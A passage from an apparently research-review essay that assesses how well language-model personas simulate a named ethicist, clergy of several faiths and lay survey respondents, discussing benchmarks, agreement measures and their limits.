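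Coders who don't know the source of each answer would record its verdict and its reasons. They would sort the verdict into categories that suit the letter, such as "tell her", "don't tell her" or "tell her only if she asks", and note how firm it is. They would then list the reasons and mark the one that decides the matter. Rewriting all the answers in plain prose beforehand would help keep the coders from recognising Appiah.

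Agreement on verdicts means little without a baseline. If Appiah recommends honesty in 14 letters out of 20, a program that always recommends honesty matches him 70% of the time. A second baseline is the score of the same model without the persona. If adding his name and his books does not improve on that score, the persona has contributed only a writing style. Twenty letters are too few to tell whether it does, but Appiah writes every week, so two years of columns would provide about a hundred.

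The model's reasons need two scores: the share of Appiah's reasons that the model also gives, and the share of the model's reasons that Appiah also gives. If Appiah gives four reasons and the model gives those four plus eight others, it scores 100% on the first and 33% on the second.

A study by Zhu and Lazar shows why the second score is necessary. They took 100 moral cases for which philosophers had listed the considerations a good analysis should cover, and had models write their own lists. The lists from three leading models captured between 83.6% and 89% of what the philosophers had included. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, captured 86.2% when it wrote a list, even though its ordinary answers to the same cases covered only 53.5%. In a wider comparison, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. They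 were testing whether models can recognise moral considerations, so for their purpose the additions count in the models' favour. In a simulation of one ethicist, most of these additions are errors, because choosing which three or four things to mention is part of how he judges.

Even so, a column is short, and Appiah may accept reasons he had no room to print. He could help by striking out the reasons he rejects, as Peter Singer did in effect with his chatbot's appeal to the precautionary principle, and by answering some of his old letters again to show how consistent he is.

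The test should include conversation as well as letters if the simulation will take part in a debate. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested a sum in its chats with participants, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues infer that the model was adapting to the person it was advising. A persona could match Appiah's published verdicts and still abandon them when somebody disagreed.

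### The nearest existing studies

No published study appears to have compared a simulated Appiah with the real one in this way. The closest in design is *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compared four models' answers to 51 research ethics cases with an expert's opinion on each case. The researchers divided the opinions and answers into five parts and scored the similarity of corresponding parts from 0 to 1. The models' overall scores were between 0.41 and 0.45. They did worst on the proposed resolution, the part closest to a verdict, where they scored from 0.25 to 0.30.

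Those numbers can't be read as rates of agreement. The scores combine four measures of how much two texts resemble each other, and such measures can miss whether the verdicts agree. "She should report her supervisor" and "She should not report her supervisor" share nearly all their words. Two answers that make the same recommendation in different words may score lower than that pair. The models were also giving their own answers, since they weren't told to answer as the expert.

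*Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four inexpensive models with the most popular qualifying comment on each of 11,565 posts to a relationship advice forum on Reddit. The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as people did, so they seemed to detect the same problems. On 153 posts, many of them about abuse or threats to safety, at least 70% of the qualifying comments used language about leaving the relationship. But the models recommended leaving only about half as often as the human commenters did on those posts.

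Van Nuenen stresses that the commenters like blunt advice. The models had not been told to imitate them, and he counted words and phrases instead of having people judge each verdict. The result is still a useful warning for a test of reasons, because a simulation could mention everything Appiah notices about a marriage and still stop short of the advice he would give.

Meincke and colleagues found a hint of the same thing. On four of their 20 dilemmas, people were less willing to choose the AI after reading its advice than other people had been before reading any. These were among the less emotional letters, about matters such as moving unattended beach gear or paying for admission to a Confederate historical site. The researchers saw that Appiah had told these letter-writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. They noticed this difference only because the four dilemmas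 had produced odd results. Their materials are public, so anyone could check the verdicts in the other 16 pairs.

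## Simulated clergy and religious believers

People who ask a rabbi, a priest or a mufti (a scholar qualified to give opinions on Islamic law) usually want a religious tradition's answer, whereas Appiah gives his readers his own opinion. Much of the tradition is in writing, which ought to make simulation easier. But clergy need more than knowledge of the texts, and Shi and Haupt's models predicted philosophers' views least accurately in philosophy of religion.

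A religious ruling depends on which authorities one consults and how much weight each gets. The rabbi and law professor Michael Broyde explains in *AI and Jewish Law* that Jewish communities weigh the same authorities differently, so logic alone can't settle what the law is. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the schools of Islamic law, which apply different methods to the same texts and reach different but valid rulings. A model's ruling could therefore be acceptable to one school but wrong as a simulation of a scholar from another. The scoring guide for *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic finance, suits this kind of comparison because it checks whether a model's answer has the same ruling, justification and conditions as a real fatwa, or legal opinion, while allowing any wording.

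The simulation also has to reflect which questions the tradition leaves open. A writer in Torah Tidbits (2026) asked three models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods that have one correct answer, but their answers differed on foods whose blessing authorities dispute.

Finally, clergy answer a particular person. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jan, 2026) points out that a mufti takes the questioner's circumstances into account. An article in The Jerusalem Post argues that the only way to understand Jewish law is to watch an expert answer hundreds of real questions. If so, published texts leave out part of what a simulation needs. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) gives the example of someone who feels unsafe at home and whose spouse says the church's teaching on submission means staying. A pastor who only explained what the Bible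 says about marriage would miss the danger.

### Five reviewers played by one model

Chao's benchmark has 120 questions about Christian belief and pastoral care. Fourteen models answered them under four conditions. The first had no special instructions, and the second had instructions about using sources, respecting the user's choices and recommending human help. The third added the user's tradition, and the fourth also asked for a comparison of Christian views. Three judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100. The instructions raised the average score from 87.2 to 91.1, while adding the user's tradition made no significant difference overall.

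To check the judges, Chao had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score some of the answers as five reviewers: a Southern Baptist pastor, a Roman Catholic theologian, an Eastern Orthodox priest, a Presbyterian pastor, and a hospital chaplain from the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal church. Each persona rated all 14 models' answers to 30 questions under the four conditions, for a total of 8,400 ratings.

The five raters agreed closely. Chao measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Alpha was 0.886 for whether an answer recommended human help when it should, and 0.882 for theological and pastoral quality.

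Real clergy from these churches would divide differently depending on the question. Catholics, Orthodox and Presbyterians baptise infants, but Southern Baptists and the Assemblies of God do not. Presbyterians and the Assemblies of God ordain women, and the other three don't. Only the Catholic would accept the authority of the pope. Chao reports no scores for individual personas, so the published figures can't show whether the five personas ever divided along these lines.

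A single alpha for all 30 questions can hide such divisions. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Alpha would be about 0.89 if the five personas agreed perfectly on 26 questions but, on the other four, two of them scored every answer 20 points lower than the other three did. It would also be about 0.89 if doctrine never divided the personas and their ratings merely varied at random by about 4 points. One would hope for the first result from personas representing five churches, whereas the second would look like the same reviewer simulated five times.

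Close agreement is not necessarily a mistake, though. In one of Chao's examples, a mixed-denomination family asks for a comparison of infant and adult baptism without caricature. A Baptist and a Catholic could agree that an answer describes both views fairly while disagreeing about baptism. The personas were grading other models' answers and were not asked whether a couple should have their baby baptised. A moral panel would need them to answer such questions.

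Having GPT-5.4 rate each answer five times with no persona would show how much of the agreement comes from the model itself. The individual ratings could also show whether the Catholic and Orthodox personas object where their churches would. Chao's scoring treats the sacraments and ordination as secondary matters, which Chao acknowledges is a Protestant way to rank them.

In *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 50 ordinary pastoral questions seven times, each time from the authoritative texts of a different Protestant tradition. On 78% of the questions, all seven answers gave the same practical advice. Protestants may agree that often, but models from a single family both wrote and compared the answers, so some of the agreement may come from the models. The disagreements mainly concerned the use of force, oaths, bodily and calendar rules, and money and household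 rules. They are more reassuring, because force and oaths have divided Anabaptists from other Protestants since the Reformation.

Chao's personas were also strict. Their average score was lower than the automated judges' score for 92.3% of the answers, and the mean difference over all answers was 9 points. Chao infers that the judges are lenient and that their scores are upper bounds on what human reviewers from these traditions would give. This assumes that the personas are about as strict as real clergy. But they might be strict because their prompts describe people with strong convictions, or because GPT-5.4 gives lower scores than the three judges whatever its persona.

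No human clergy had checked the ratings when Chao published them. Chao calls the exercise a preliminary check and plans to recruit three to five ministers, theologians or chaplains from evangelical, Catholic and mainline Protestant backgrounds. With so few people, a disagreement between a Catholic and an evangelical could reflect their churches' views or just their own.

Until then, the exercise is useful mainly for deciding what the human reviewers should read first. The personas and the judges differed by more than 10 points on 617 of the 1,680 answers, and Chao has scheduled those for review first. The ratings also suggest that GPT-5.4 applies the scoring guide consistently. They can't show that the judges are valid substitutes for clergy, because nobody has yet compared the personas with clergy either.

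### Earlier personas and their stereotypes

GPT-5.4's clergy may be too alike, but two years earlier, religious personas often differed for bad reasons. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) gave seven models 19 one-line identities: devout, practising and cultural versions of a Jew, a Catholic, a Protestant, a Muslim, a Buddhist and a Hindu, plus a non-religious person. Each persona read short accounts of real events, such as "When my grandmother died", and named the main emotion it would feel. The study used 7,586 events and three wordings of the instructions, which produced about three million answers.

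Some models sometimes refused to play certain roles. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, refused 55.6% of the time when asked to respond as a Jew and 31.8% as a Muslim, but almost never as a non-religious person. The next generation refused much less often, and GPT-4o never refused.

The answers were often crude. All the models tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists. The emotion Llama 3 8B most often attributed to Jews was "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining. The Llama 2 models commonly gave Hindus *ahimsa* and *dharma*, which are principles of nonviolence and right conduct rather than emotions, while the Llama 3 models mostly gave them *krodha*, or wrath. These answers describe the same group so differently that at least one generation of models must have been badly wrong.

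Like Shi and Haupt, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which may have exaggerated the simulated Buddhists' compassion. The setting can't explain the answer "kvetch", because few people of any religion would name complaining as their main emotion.

GPT-4o used almost no religious vocabulary and gave similar emotions to every group except Buddhists. This could be an improvement or persona collapse. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared the personas with each other and not with believers, so their results can't show which it is.

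### What models leave out when nobody mentions religion

A model given a persona may return to the habits it already had. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, used a benchmark called AllFaith to measure one such habit, how often models bring up religion when answering personal and ethical questions that don't mention it.

The researchers collected 343 questions, 205 of them from real conversations with ChatGPT and the rest from universities and faith groups. Examples include "How to practice forgiveness?" and "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" They then surveyed 1,125 Americans, each of whom rated ten questions from 1 to 5 on whether an answer should be expected to refer to religion. The average rating was about 3, or "maybe". For the final benchmark, they kept the 150 questions on which models fell furthest short of people's expectations.

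Twenty-seven models answered each of the 150 questions once, with no other instructions. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked the answers for any mention of a religious idea, practice or leader. About one answer in twelve mentioned religion (an average score of 0.084).

That figure is low partly because the researchers chose the questions for the mismatch, so it is weak evidence of how often models mention religion in general. The judge may also have been stricter than the stated rule. In one published example, GPT-5.4 suggested that someone who had made many mistakes in the past year talk to a "spiritual advisor", among others, and the reply still scored zero. On the full set of 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour was only 0.26, which is better evidence that models do not bring up religion where people expect it.

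Wingate and colleagues conclude that models bring up religion for abstract questions, such as what happens after death, but seldom as a resource for everyday decisions. But they list grief and happiness in one passage among the themes where models mentioned religion most, and in another among those where models mentioned it least. The two passages use different names for the categories, so they may describe different versions of the question set. The general shortage of religion in the models' answers is better established than the contrast between abstract and practical questions.

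If the contrast holds, a simulated imam, for example, might speak fluently about the afterlife but advise a quarrelling couple much as the model would with no persona, leaving out prayer, religious duties and the mosque. Researchers would miss this problem if they tested the persona only on theology.

The default also treats religions differently. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports that models asked about converting from one religion to another, and then about the reverse, were consistently more positive about some directions than others. The paper does not call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and how much they require of them. Still, these leanings may appear when a model lapses from a persona into its default.

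### Keeping to a tradition under pressure

AllFaith did not assign the models a religion, so it can't show whether they abandon one they are given. FaithfulBench comes closer to testing this. Kadous and colleagues wrote 555 dilemmas from seven religious traditions and from secular philosophy. The model advises a user who faces the dilemma, and the user then pushes back. In one version, the model is not told the user's tradition. In another, one line says that the user is, for example, a practising Catholic who wants to live by that faith. In the third, the model gets a one-page guide to the tradition.

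Two models scored the advice from −1, for advice that runs against the tradition, to +1, for advice that a wise companion from that tradition would endorse. These are the averages after the user has pushed back:

| Model | Tradition not stated | One line | One-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Inkling | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
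| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | 0.37 |

A single line helped every model a good deal, mostly by improving the first answer. Keeping to that answer was harder. In one conversation, a Catholic has to decide by Friday whether to support an assisted death for a father with terminal cancer. GPT-5.6 Terra first explained that the Church can't approve it, described palliative care as the faithful alternative and suggested calling a priest. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside, it agreed and wrote that "in secular proxy ethics, his autonomous choice carries very great weight", and its score fell from +1 to −1.

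Models given only the one-line description gave up at least part of a correct first answer about 17% of the time, and did so less often when they had the guide. Kadous and colleagues compared pairs of conversations in which the same model, discussing the same dilemma, was asked to set religion aside. The model gave way only with the one-line description in 424 pairs, and only with the guide in 54. When models gave way, they typically kept the practical advice and dropped the religious requirement.

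These models were advising believers and had not been told to speak as clergy. A clergy persona might hold its position better, because the religion is its own and not the user's. But a moral panel would put the persona under this kind of pressure, since a secular member is likely to ask the priest for an argument that doesn't depend on faith. A real priest could offer one without changing his mind. The results support giving simulated clergy a full guide to their tradition and checking their verdicts again at the end of the debate.

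Models scored the conversations without human raters, and one of the scoring models was also tested. Reviewers competent in each tradition audited the material for Sunni Islam, Judaism and Catholicism by reading a sample of ten dilemmas from each.

FaithfulBench measures Catholic advice against the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. This standard suits a simulated priest better than a simulated parishioner, because many Catholics disagree with the Catechism about something. A hundred simulated Catholics who all scored +1 would not represent a real congregation well. "Protestant" is too broad a label even for clergy. When Kadous and colleagues tried a single guide for six Protestant denominations, the average score was 0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas and 0.32 on Methodist ones, and they abandoned that version.

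### Comparisons with real muftis and rabbis

Jan tested whether GPT-4o could report the rulings of particular Islamic authorities. In June 2025, Jan asked it what each of 14 scholars and institutions says about yoga, which some forbid because of its Hindu origins and others allow as physical exercise. All 14 had published their fatwas online. By Jan's count, the model reported six of the rulings correctly and eight incorrectly, and every mistake made the authority seem more permissive than it was.

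Some of the errors were serious. GPT-4o described the preacher Assim al-Hakeem as permitting yoga, but it linked to a video in which he forbids it and quoted another scholar named al-Hakeem as support. For a Zambian institution that forbids yoga, it inferred permission from a fatwa about cupping, a treatment that applies heated cups to the skin. In three cases it failed to find an available ruling and guessed that the authority would allow yoga.

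Three of the eight mistakes are debatable. In Jan's own summaries, the Egyptian authority objects to the name "yoga" but not to the physical movements, the Malaysian council forbids yoga with religious elements, and the website IslamWeb holds that a stripped-down version may be permissible. In GPT-4o's answers, all three allow purely physical or secular yoga. The table shows GPT-4o's score with and without these three mistakes, next to the score of a program that gives the same answer for every authority.

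| Respondent | Right by Jan's count | Right if the three debatable answers count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Always "allowed if purely physical" | 4 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

Either way, GPT-4o got only two more right than the fixed answer: the Muslim Judicial Council of South Africa and the preacher Zakir Naik. Jan thinks their bans were prominent enough online for the model to have learned them. The fixed answer would also err only in the permissive direction. This pattern is what one would expect if the model gave a default answer about yoga except for authorities well represented in its training data. One topic and one old model can't show how common this is, but a panel of muftis simulated this way would have disagreed much less than the real one.

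Models' knowledge of Islamic law also varies between schools. *IslamicLegalBench* cites an earlier benchmark, *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), in which GPT-4o answered 56% of questions correctly for the Hanafi school of Sunni law and 37% for the Maliki school. *IslamicLegalBench* itself, by Elmahjub and colleagues, tested nine models on 718 tasks drawn from 38 legal texts. The best model answered correctly 67.65% of the time and made things up 21.25% of the time. Six of the nine accepted false premises in more than 40% of the questions that contained them, whereas a mufti has to notice when a question rests on a mistake.

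Readers cannot detect these problems from how fluent an answer is. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) rated several systems' answers about Islam and gave the highest scores for fluency. Several of the systems were less consistent in legal reasoning and sometimes simplified rulings on which the legal schools differ.

In 2023, Broyde tested GPT-4's reasoning on a question with almost no precedent. Jewish men descended from the biblical priests recite a blessing over the congregation, and Broyde had written an article concluding that those in same-sex relationships may do so. He gave GPT-4 the sources he had used, none of which discusses the case, and asked for its opinion. It answered that such a man "may technically still be allowed" to give the blessing, because his transgression does not change his status as a priest. Broyde recognised this as the core of the right argument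 and was surprised by how good the answer was.

A colleague then asked GPT-4 the same question without the sources. It described conservative and progressive opinions in general terms and cited no legal texts. Broyde judged the answer "almost worthless" as Jewish law. So the model could follow an argument through texts a rabbi had selected. Another of Broyde's readers, Steven Weiner, objected that selecting the texts had been much of the work, since thousands of others might have seemed relevant.

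GPT-4 also gave a different verdict when Broyde asked for a longer essay, writing that many authorities would probably consider the man ineligible. This is one expert's opinion of one case, and Broyde knew which answers were the machine's when he compared them with his own ruling. But he assessed the reasons as well as the verdict, which few of the larger studies do.

### Chatbots in the role of clergy

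Companies and enthusiasts have already built chatbots that do some of a rabbi's work. J. Weekly describes Rebbe.io, which uses digitised Jewish texts to answer practical questions, such as whether one may walk down a hallway with motion-sensor lights on the Sabbath, and gives references. Broyde's comparison suggests that access to the texts should help. Users can check the answers against the references, although these don't show which authorities a particular rabbi would follow.

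Specialised chatbots can still misrepresent the people they cite. The Forward's *Does the Orthodox ChatGPT think women can be rabbis?* reports a conversation about the safety of the coronavirus vaccine with a chatbot for Orthodox Jews. The chatbot said some rabbis had expressed concerns, and it named three when the journalist asked. One had in fact told people to consult their doctors. Another had encouraged Orthodox Jews of all ages to get vaccinated, and reportedly received threats for it. The third had died in 1995. A debate among rabbis is plausible, so a reader who didn't know these three would have had no reason to doubt the chatbot's claim.

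Religious authorities have responded mostly by limiting how believers may use AI. According to iAfrica, Egypt's official body for Islamic legal opinions, Dar al-Ifta, has ruled that Muslims may not rely on AI alone to interpret the Quran, citing the risk of conjecture and error. In *Can Muslims Use ChatGPT for Fiqh Questions?*, the American imam Farhan Siddiqi (2026) allows Muslims to use ChatGPT as a research tool for questions of Islamic law, but not as a mufti.

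Part of this objection is about authority, and better accuracy would not remove it. Jan argues that a fatwa from a qualified scholar is valid even when another scholar disagrees, and that a machine's answer has no such standing even when it matches a scholar's. A simulated deliberator doesn't need that standing just to predict what a mufti would say, but it would if people treated the panel's conclusion as binding on believers.

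In *The Robot Rabbi*, Brand told ChatGPT-5 that he was an observant Jew and asked it to be his rabbi and rule on his questions. It declined to give final rulings and offered to help him study the sources instead. That may be good advice for a user, but a panel that wants to know how a rabbi would decide gets no verdict. Real rabbis sometimes decline to rule too, for instance when a question is beyond their learning or they need to know more about the person asking. A faithful simulation would decline in the same cases as the rabbi and answer in the others.

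## Simulated laypeople: opinion surveys, interviews and the reasonable person

Simulations of laypeople have been tested more thoroughly than simulations of moral philosophers or clergy. Most laypeople have published nothing about morality and don't speak for a written tradition as clergy do, but pollsters have questioned them for decades, and researchers can pay a thousand of them to answer the same questions twice. The simulations' results range from excellent to poor, sometimes for the same model.

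### A correlation of 0.95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports the most quoted favourable result. GPT-3.5 rated 464 short moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The bad acts in the scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025).

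The forum post *How are those AI participants doing anyway* explains that each prompt gave GPT-3.5 an instruction, some example scenarios and the new one. The model answered without being asked to play anyone, so the result means that its default answers rank acts much as the average participant does.

A model can match a group's average without matching any one person in it. In the earlier example, the ten undecided personas matched the philosophers' average but no individual philosopher. Even when people are less divided, a single rating per scenario can't capture the difference between strict and lenient participants.

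A model's ratings also correlate less with one person's ratings than with the average. If individual ratings of a scenario vary around their average as much as the averages vary between scenarios, a correlation of 0.95 with the averages becomes about 0.67 with a typical individual (0.95 divided by √2). All of that 0.67 comes from judgments people share, such as that assault is worse than rudeness.

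Mixing mild and severe acts makes a high correlation easier to reach. A correlation of 0.95 leaves errors about 31% as large as the spread of the human averages. In a harder set of cases, where the model's predicted differences are a third as large but its errors are the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.71. The dilemmas people would bring to a moral panel are more like the harder set.

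Correlations also don't measure whether the ratings are right. Matthew Grizzard's group compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the correlations were high, but that the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the situations. The models rated good and neutral acts more favourably than people did and bad acts more harshly, which hardly changes the order of the acts. One model used nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This difference is partly due to averaging, because an average over hundreds of people can fall anywhere between two whole numbers.

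GPT-3.5's answers also varied less than people's do. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with the model in place of the participants. They could analyse only eight, and three of those gave the original result. In the other six, the model repeatedly gave the same, apparently "correct answer" to questions on which people differ, some of them about moral philosophy. So although GPT-3.5 closely tracked average moral judgments, it could not have reproduced the range of judgments found in a group of people.

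### What 85% accuracy means

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the first version of a study of 1,052 Americans chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewed each of them, using a script that sociologists had written for another project, so the scripted questions were not tailored to the later tests. It also improvised follow-up questions. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five experiments, and repeated them all two weeks later. A persona built from each person's interview transcript took the same tests.

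On 177 survey questions, the personas matched 68.85% of the participants' answers. When the participants took the survey again, they repeated 81.25% of their own answers. The headline figure of 85% is the first percentage divided by the second. For a typical participant, the persona would get about 55 of the 177 answers wrong, and the participant would change about 33 on the second attempt.

The current version of the study uses a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and includes baselines that make the figure easier to judge. The results for demographic facts, and for interviews combined with survey answers, come from a comparison using 200 of the participants.

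| Source of the answers | Answers matched | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Persona with demographic facts | 61% | 77% |
| Persona with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Persona with interview and other survey answers | 73% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer, with no information about any individual, would score 75% on the scale used for the headline result. Simulations based on interviews close half of the gap between that score and how consistently people repeat their own answers. Simulations based on demographic facts close less than a tenth of the gap, and those based on both interviews and survey answers close about two-thirds.

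A much shorter interview would work nearly as well. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the personas still matched 67.1% of answers. Personas given bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but not the person's way of talking, matched 68.7%. The personas' answers therefore depended on information about the person and hardly at all on how the person talked.

The interviews did not help predict people's choices in the economic games. In the dictator game, a player receives money and decides how much to give to someone else. Other games test whether players trust a stranger or contribute to a shared fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based personas' choices differed from people's actual choices by 0.28 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave the same error, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. Park and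 colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This is a serious limitation for moral simulation, because these games were the part of the study in which treating someone else fairly cost people money.

Of the five effects tested in the experiments, four appeared among the human participants, including one on how a person's apparent intentions affect blame. The interview-based personas showed the same four but not the fifth. However, their effects were typically about five times too large, and those of personas with only demographic facts were eight times too large. The sizes still correlated with the human ones at above 0.9 across the five experiments, which is another case of a high correlation despite large errors.

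### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Companies now sell "digital twins", personas built from detailed information about real individuals. The public dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) lets researchers build more than 2,000 of them, using each participant's answers to over 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other matters. In a first test, the twins predicted participants' answers 88% as accurately as participants reproduced their own, about the same score as the interview-based personas.

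Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave the same people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes to hiring algorithms. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six and scores 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which is high when the people who give higher answers have twins who do too.

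| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (model without a persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than personas with 14 demographic facts. They improved the ranking of people, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation among those people. Peng and colleagues give an example of how ranking can improve when accuracy does not. Two people of similar background rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while the twins answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point on average, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

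The twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave without a persona than to the people's, differing by 17.5% of the scale on average rather than 25.2%. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The typical error in the twins' averages was about what researchers would get from asking ten people at random.

Some of the errors would matter on a moral panel. The twins' answers showed more belief than people's answers that others are fair and trustworthy, and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. The twins captured differences between people less well on questions with a socially desirable answer. They were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a panel of twins would be worst at supplying the views that an educated researcher is least likely to think of.

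These results look much worse than Park and colleagues' partly because the studies were scored differently. The high correlations in the first version of the interview study came from comparing each person's answers with the persona's across questions. A model can score well on this measure using only the popularity of each answer, since nearly everyone agrees more with some statements than with others. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, which removes this advantage.

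The scoring is only part of the explanation. In the current version of their paper, Park and colleagues repeated Peng and colleagues' comparison with the generic model. Personas based on demographic facts matched the generic model on 75% of survey questions and the real person on 61%. Personas based on interviews and survey answers matched the generic model on 64% and the real person on 73%. So detailed information can make a persona answer more like the individual than like the generic model, at least on these questions. Newer models may be better at using this information, although Peng and colleagues also tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. The type of question probably matters too, because an interview about someone's life and opinions is more useful for predicting their answers to an opinion survey than their behavior in an unfamiliar experiment or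 a game with money.

A study in Taiwan falls between these two. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a voter's answers to 28 political questions and had them predict the same voter's answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents. The best model achieved nearly half of the random forest's improvement over the most common answer, a good result given that it had seen no other respondents' individual answers. But on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the models averaged 23.3% and the random forest 56.1%. Ku and colleagues think safety training may make models hedge on the subject. If so, models could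 also hedge on the most divisive moral questions.

Groups are easier to simulate than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a system that uses no interviews. The system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics and 50% for a system that gave every group the same answer. On a set of held-out questions, about 4.5% of its answers would have had to change to match the real distributions, compared with 5.6% if the national figures had been used for every group. Most of the system's apparent accuracy therefore comes from the similarity between groups.

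### The reasonable person

Courts often have to decide what a reasonable person would do or understand. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, the judge decided, without surveying viewers, that no reasonable person would take seriously an advertisement offering a fighter jet for Pepsi points. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) proposes that judges check such intuitions against the responses of language models playing members of the public.

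To test the idea, Arbel repeated three published studies of lay judgment with up to eight models and nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models answered as personas, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leans Democrat. Each session included only one version of a case, so the model couldn't compare versions and infer the experiment's purpose. Arbel counted a result as a success if changing the case moved the models' ratings in the same direction as people's.

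In the first study, someone fails to take a precaution and causes an accident, and participants judge how negligent that was. Textbooks emphasise whether the precaution was worth its cost. In Christopher Jaeger's original study, people's judgments depended much more on whether others usually take it. The models' judgments showed the same pattern, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The second study, by Roseanna Sommers, was about consent. In its scenario, a customer who wants reward points buys a product he plans to give away. In one version the clerk lies about what the product is, and in the other about whether the purchase earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, but they thought he had consented more fully when the clerk lied about the points than when the clerk lied about the product. Seven of the eight models made the same distinction about consent.

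| Judgment | People | Models with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence: effect of the precaution being common (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Negligence: effect of the precaution being worth its cost (21-point scale) | 1.11 | 4.41 |
| Consent after the lie about the product (1 to 7) | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after the lie about points (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| Importance of the lie about the product (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.00 |
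| Importance of the lie about points (1 to 7) | 6.31 | 6.41 |

The models got the directions right but exaggerated the effect of custom about twofold and the effect of cost about fourfold. For the customer misled about points, people's consent ratings were above the scale's midpoint of 4, leaning towards saying he had consented, while the models' ratings were well below it. A judge who consulted the models would get the public's answer on which lie undermines consent more, but the opposite of the public's answer on whether this customer consented.

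The third study concerned a $2.99 fee that a company had promised not to charge but had authorised in the fine print. All eight models rated the fee highest on enforceability, lower on consent and lowest on fairness. Laypeople and legally trained respondents both produced the same order, so it can't show whose judgment the models had learned. Five of the eight models gave ratings closer to those of laypeople than to those of legally trained respondents, but with so few models that could easily be chance.

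The models' training data might also have included these findings, since all three studies were published by 2021. Using separate sessions prevents a model from comparing two versions of a case, but the model may already have learned which version people judge more harshly. This is a concern because Peng and colleagues' twins strongly preferred the preselected option in a classic experiment on default effects, but not in a new one. Running thousands of sessions doesn't help either, because it makes the estimate of the models' answer more precise without adding evidence about the public.

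Custom had a larger effect than cost on Arbel's simulated public, as it does on people, but the same was true of the models without personas (8.50 points versus 6.75). Adding personas brought the effect of cost closer to the human figure and moved the effect of custom slightly further away.

A court may be able to accept that, because it wants to know what a typical person thinks and has less need to know exactly how opinions vary. Arbel recommends that judges consult the models as a reference, much like a dictionary, but remain free to depart from them and make the decision themselves.

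### Opinions tied too tightly together

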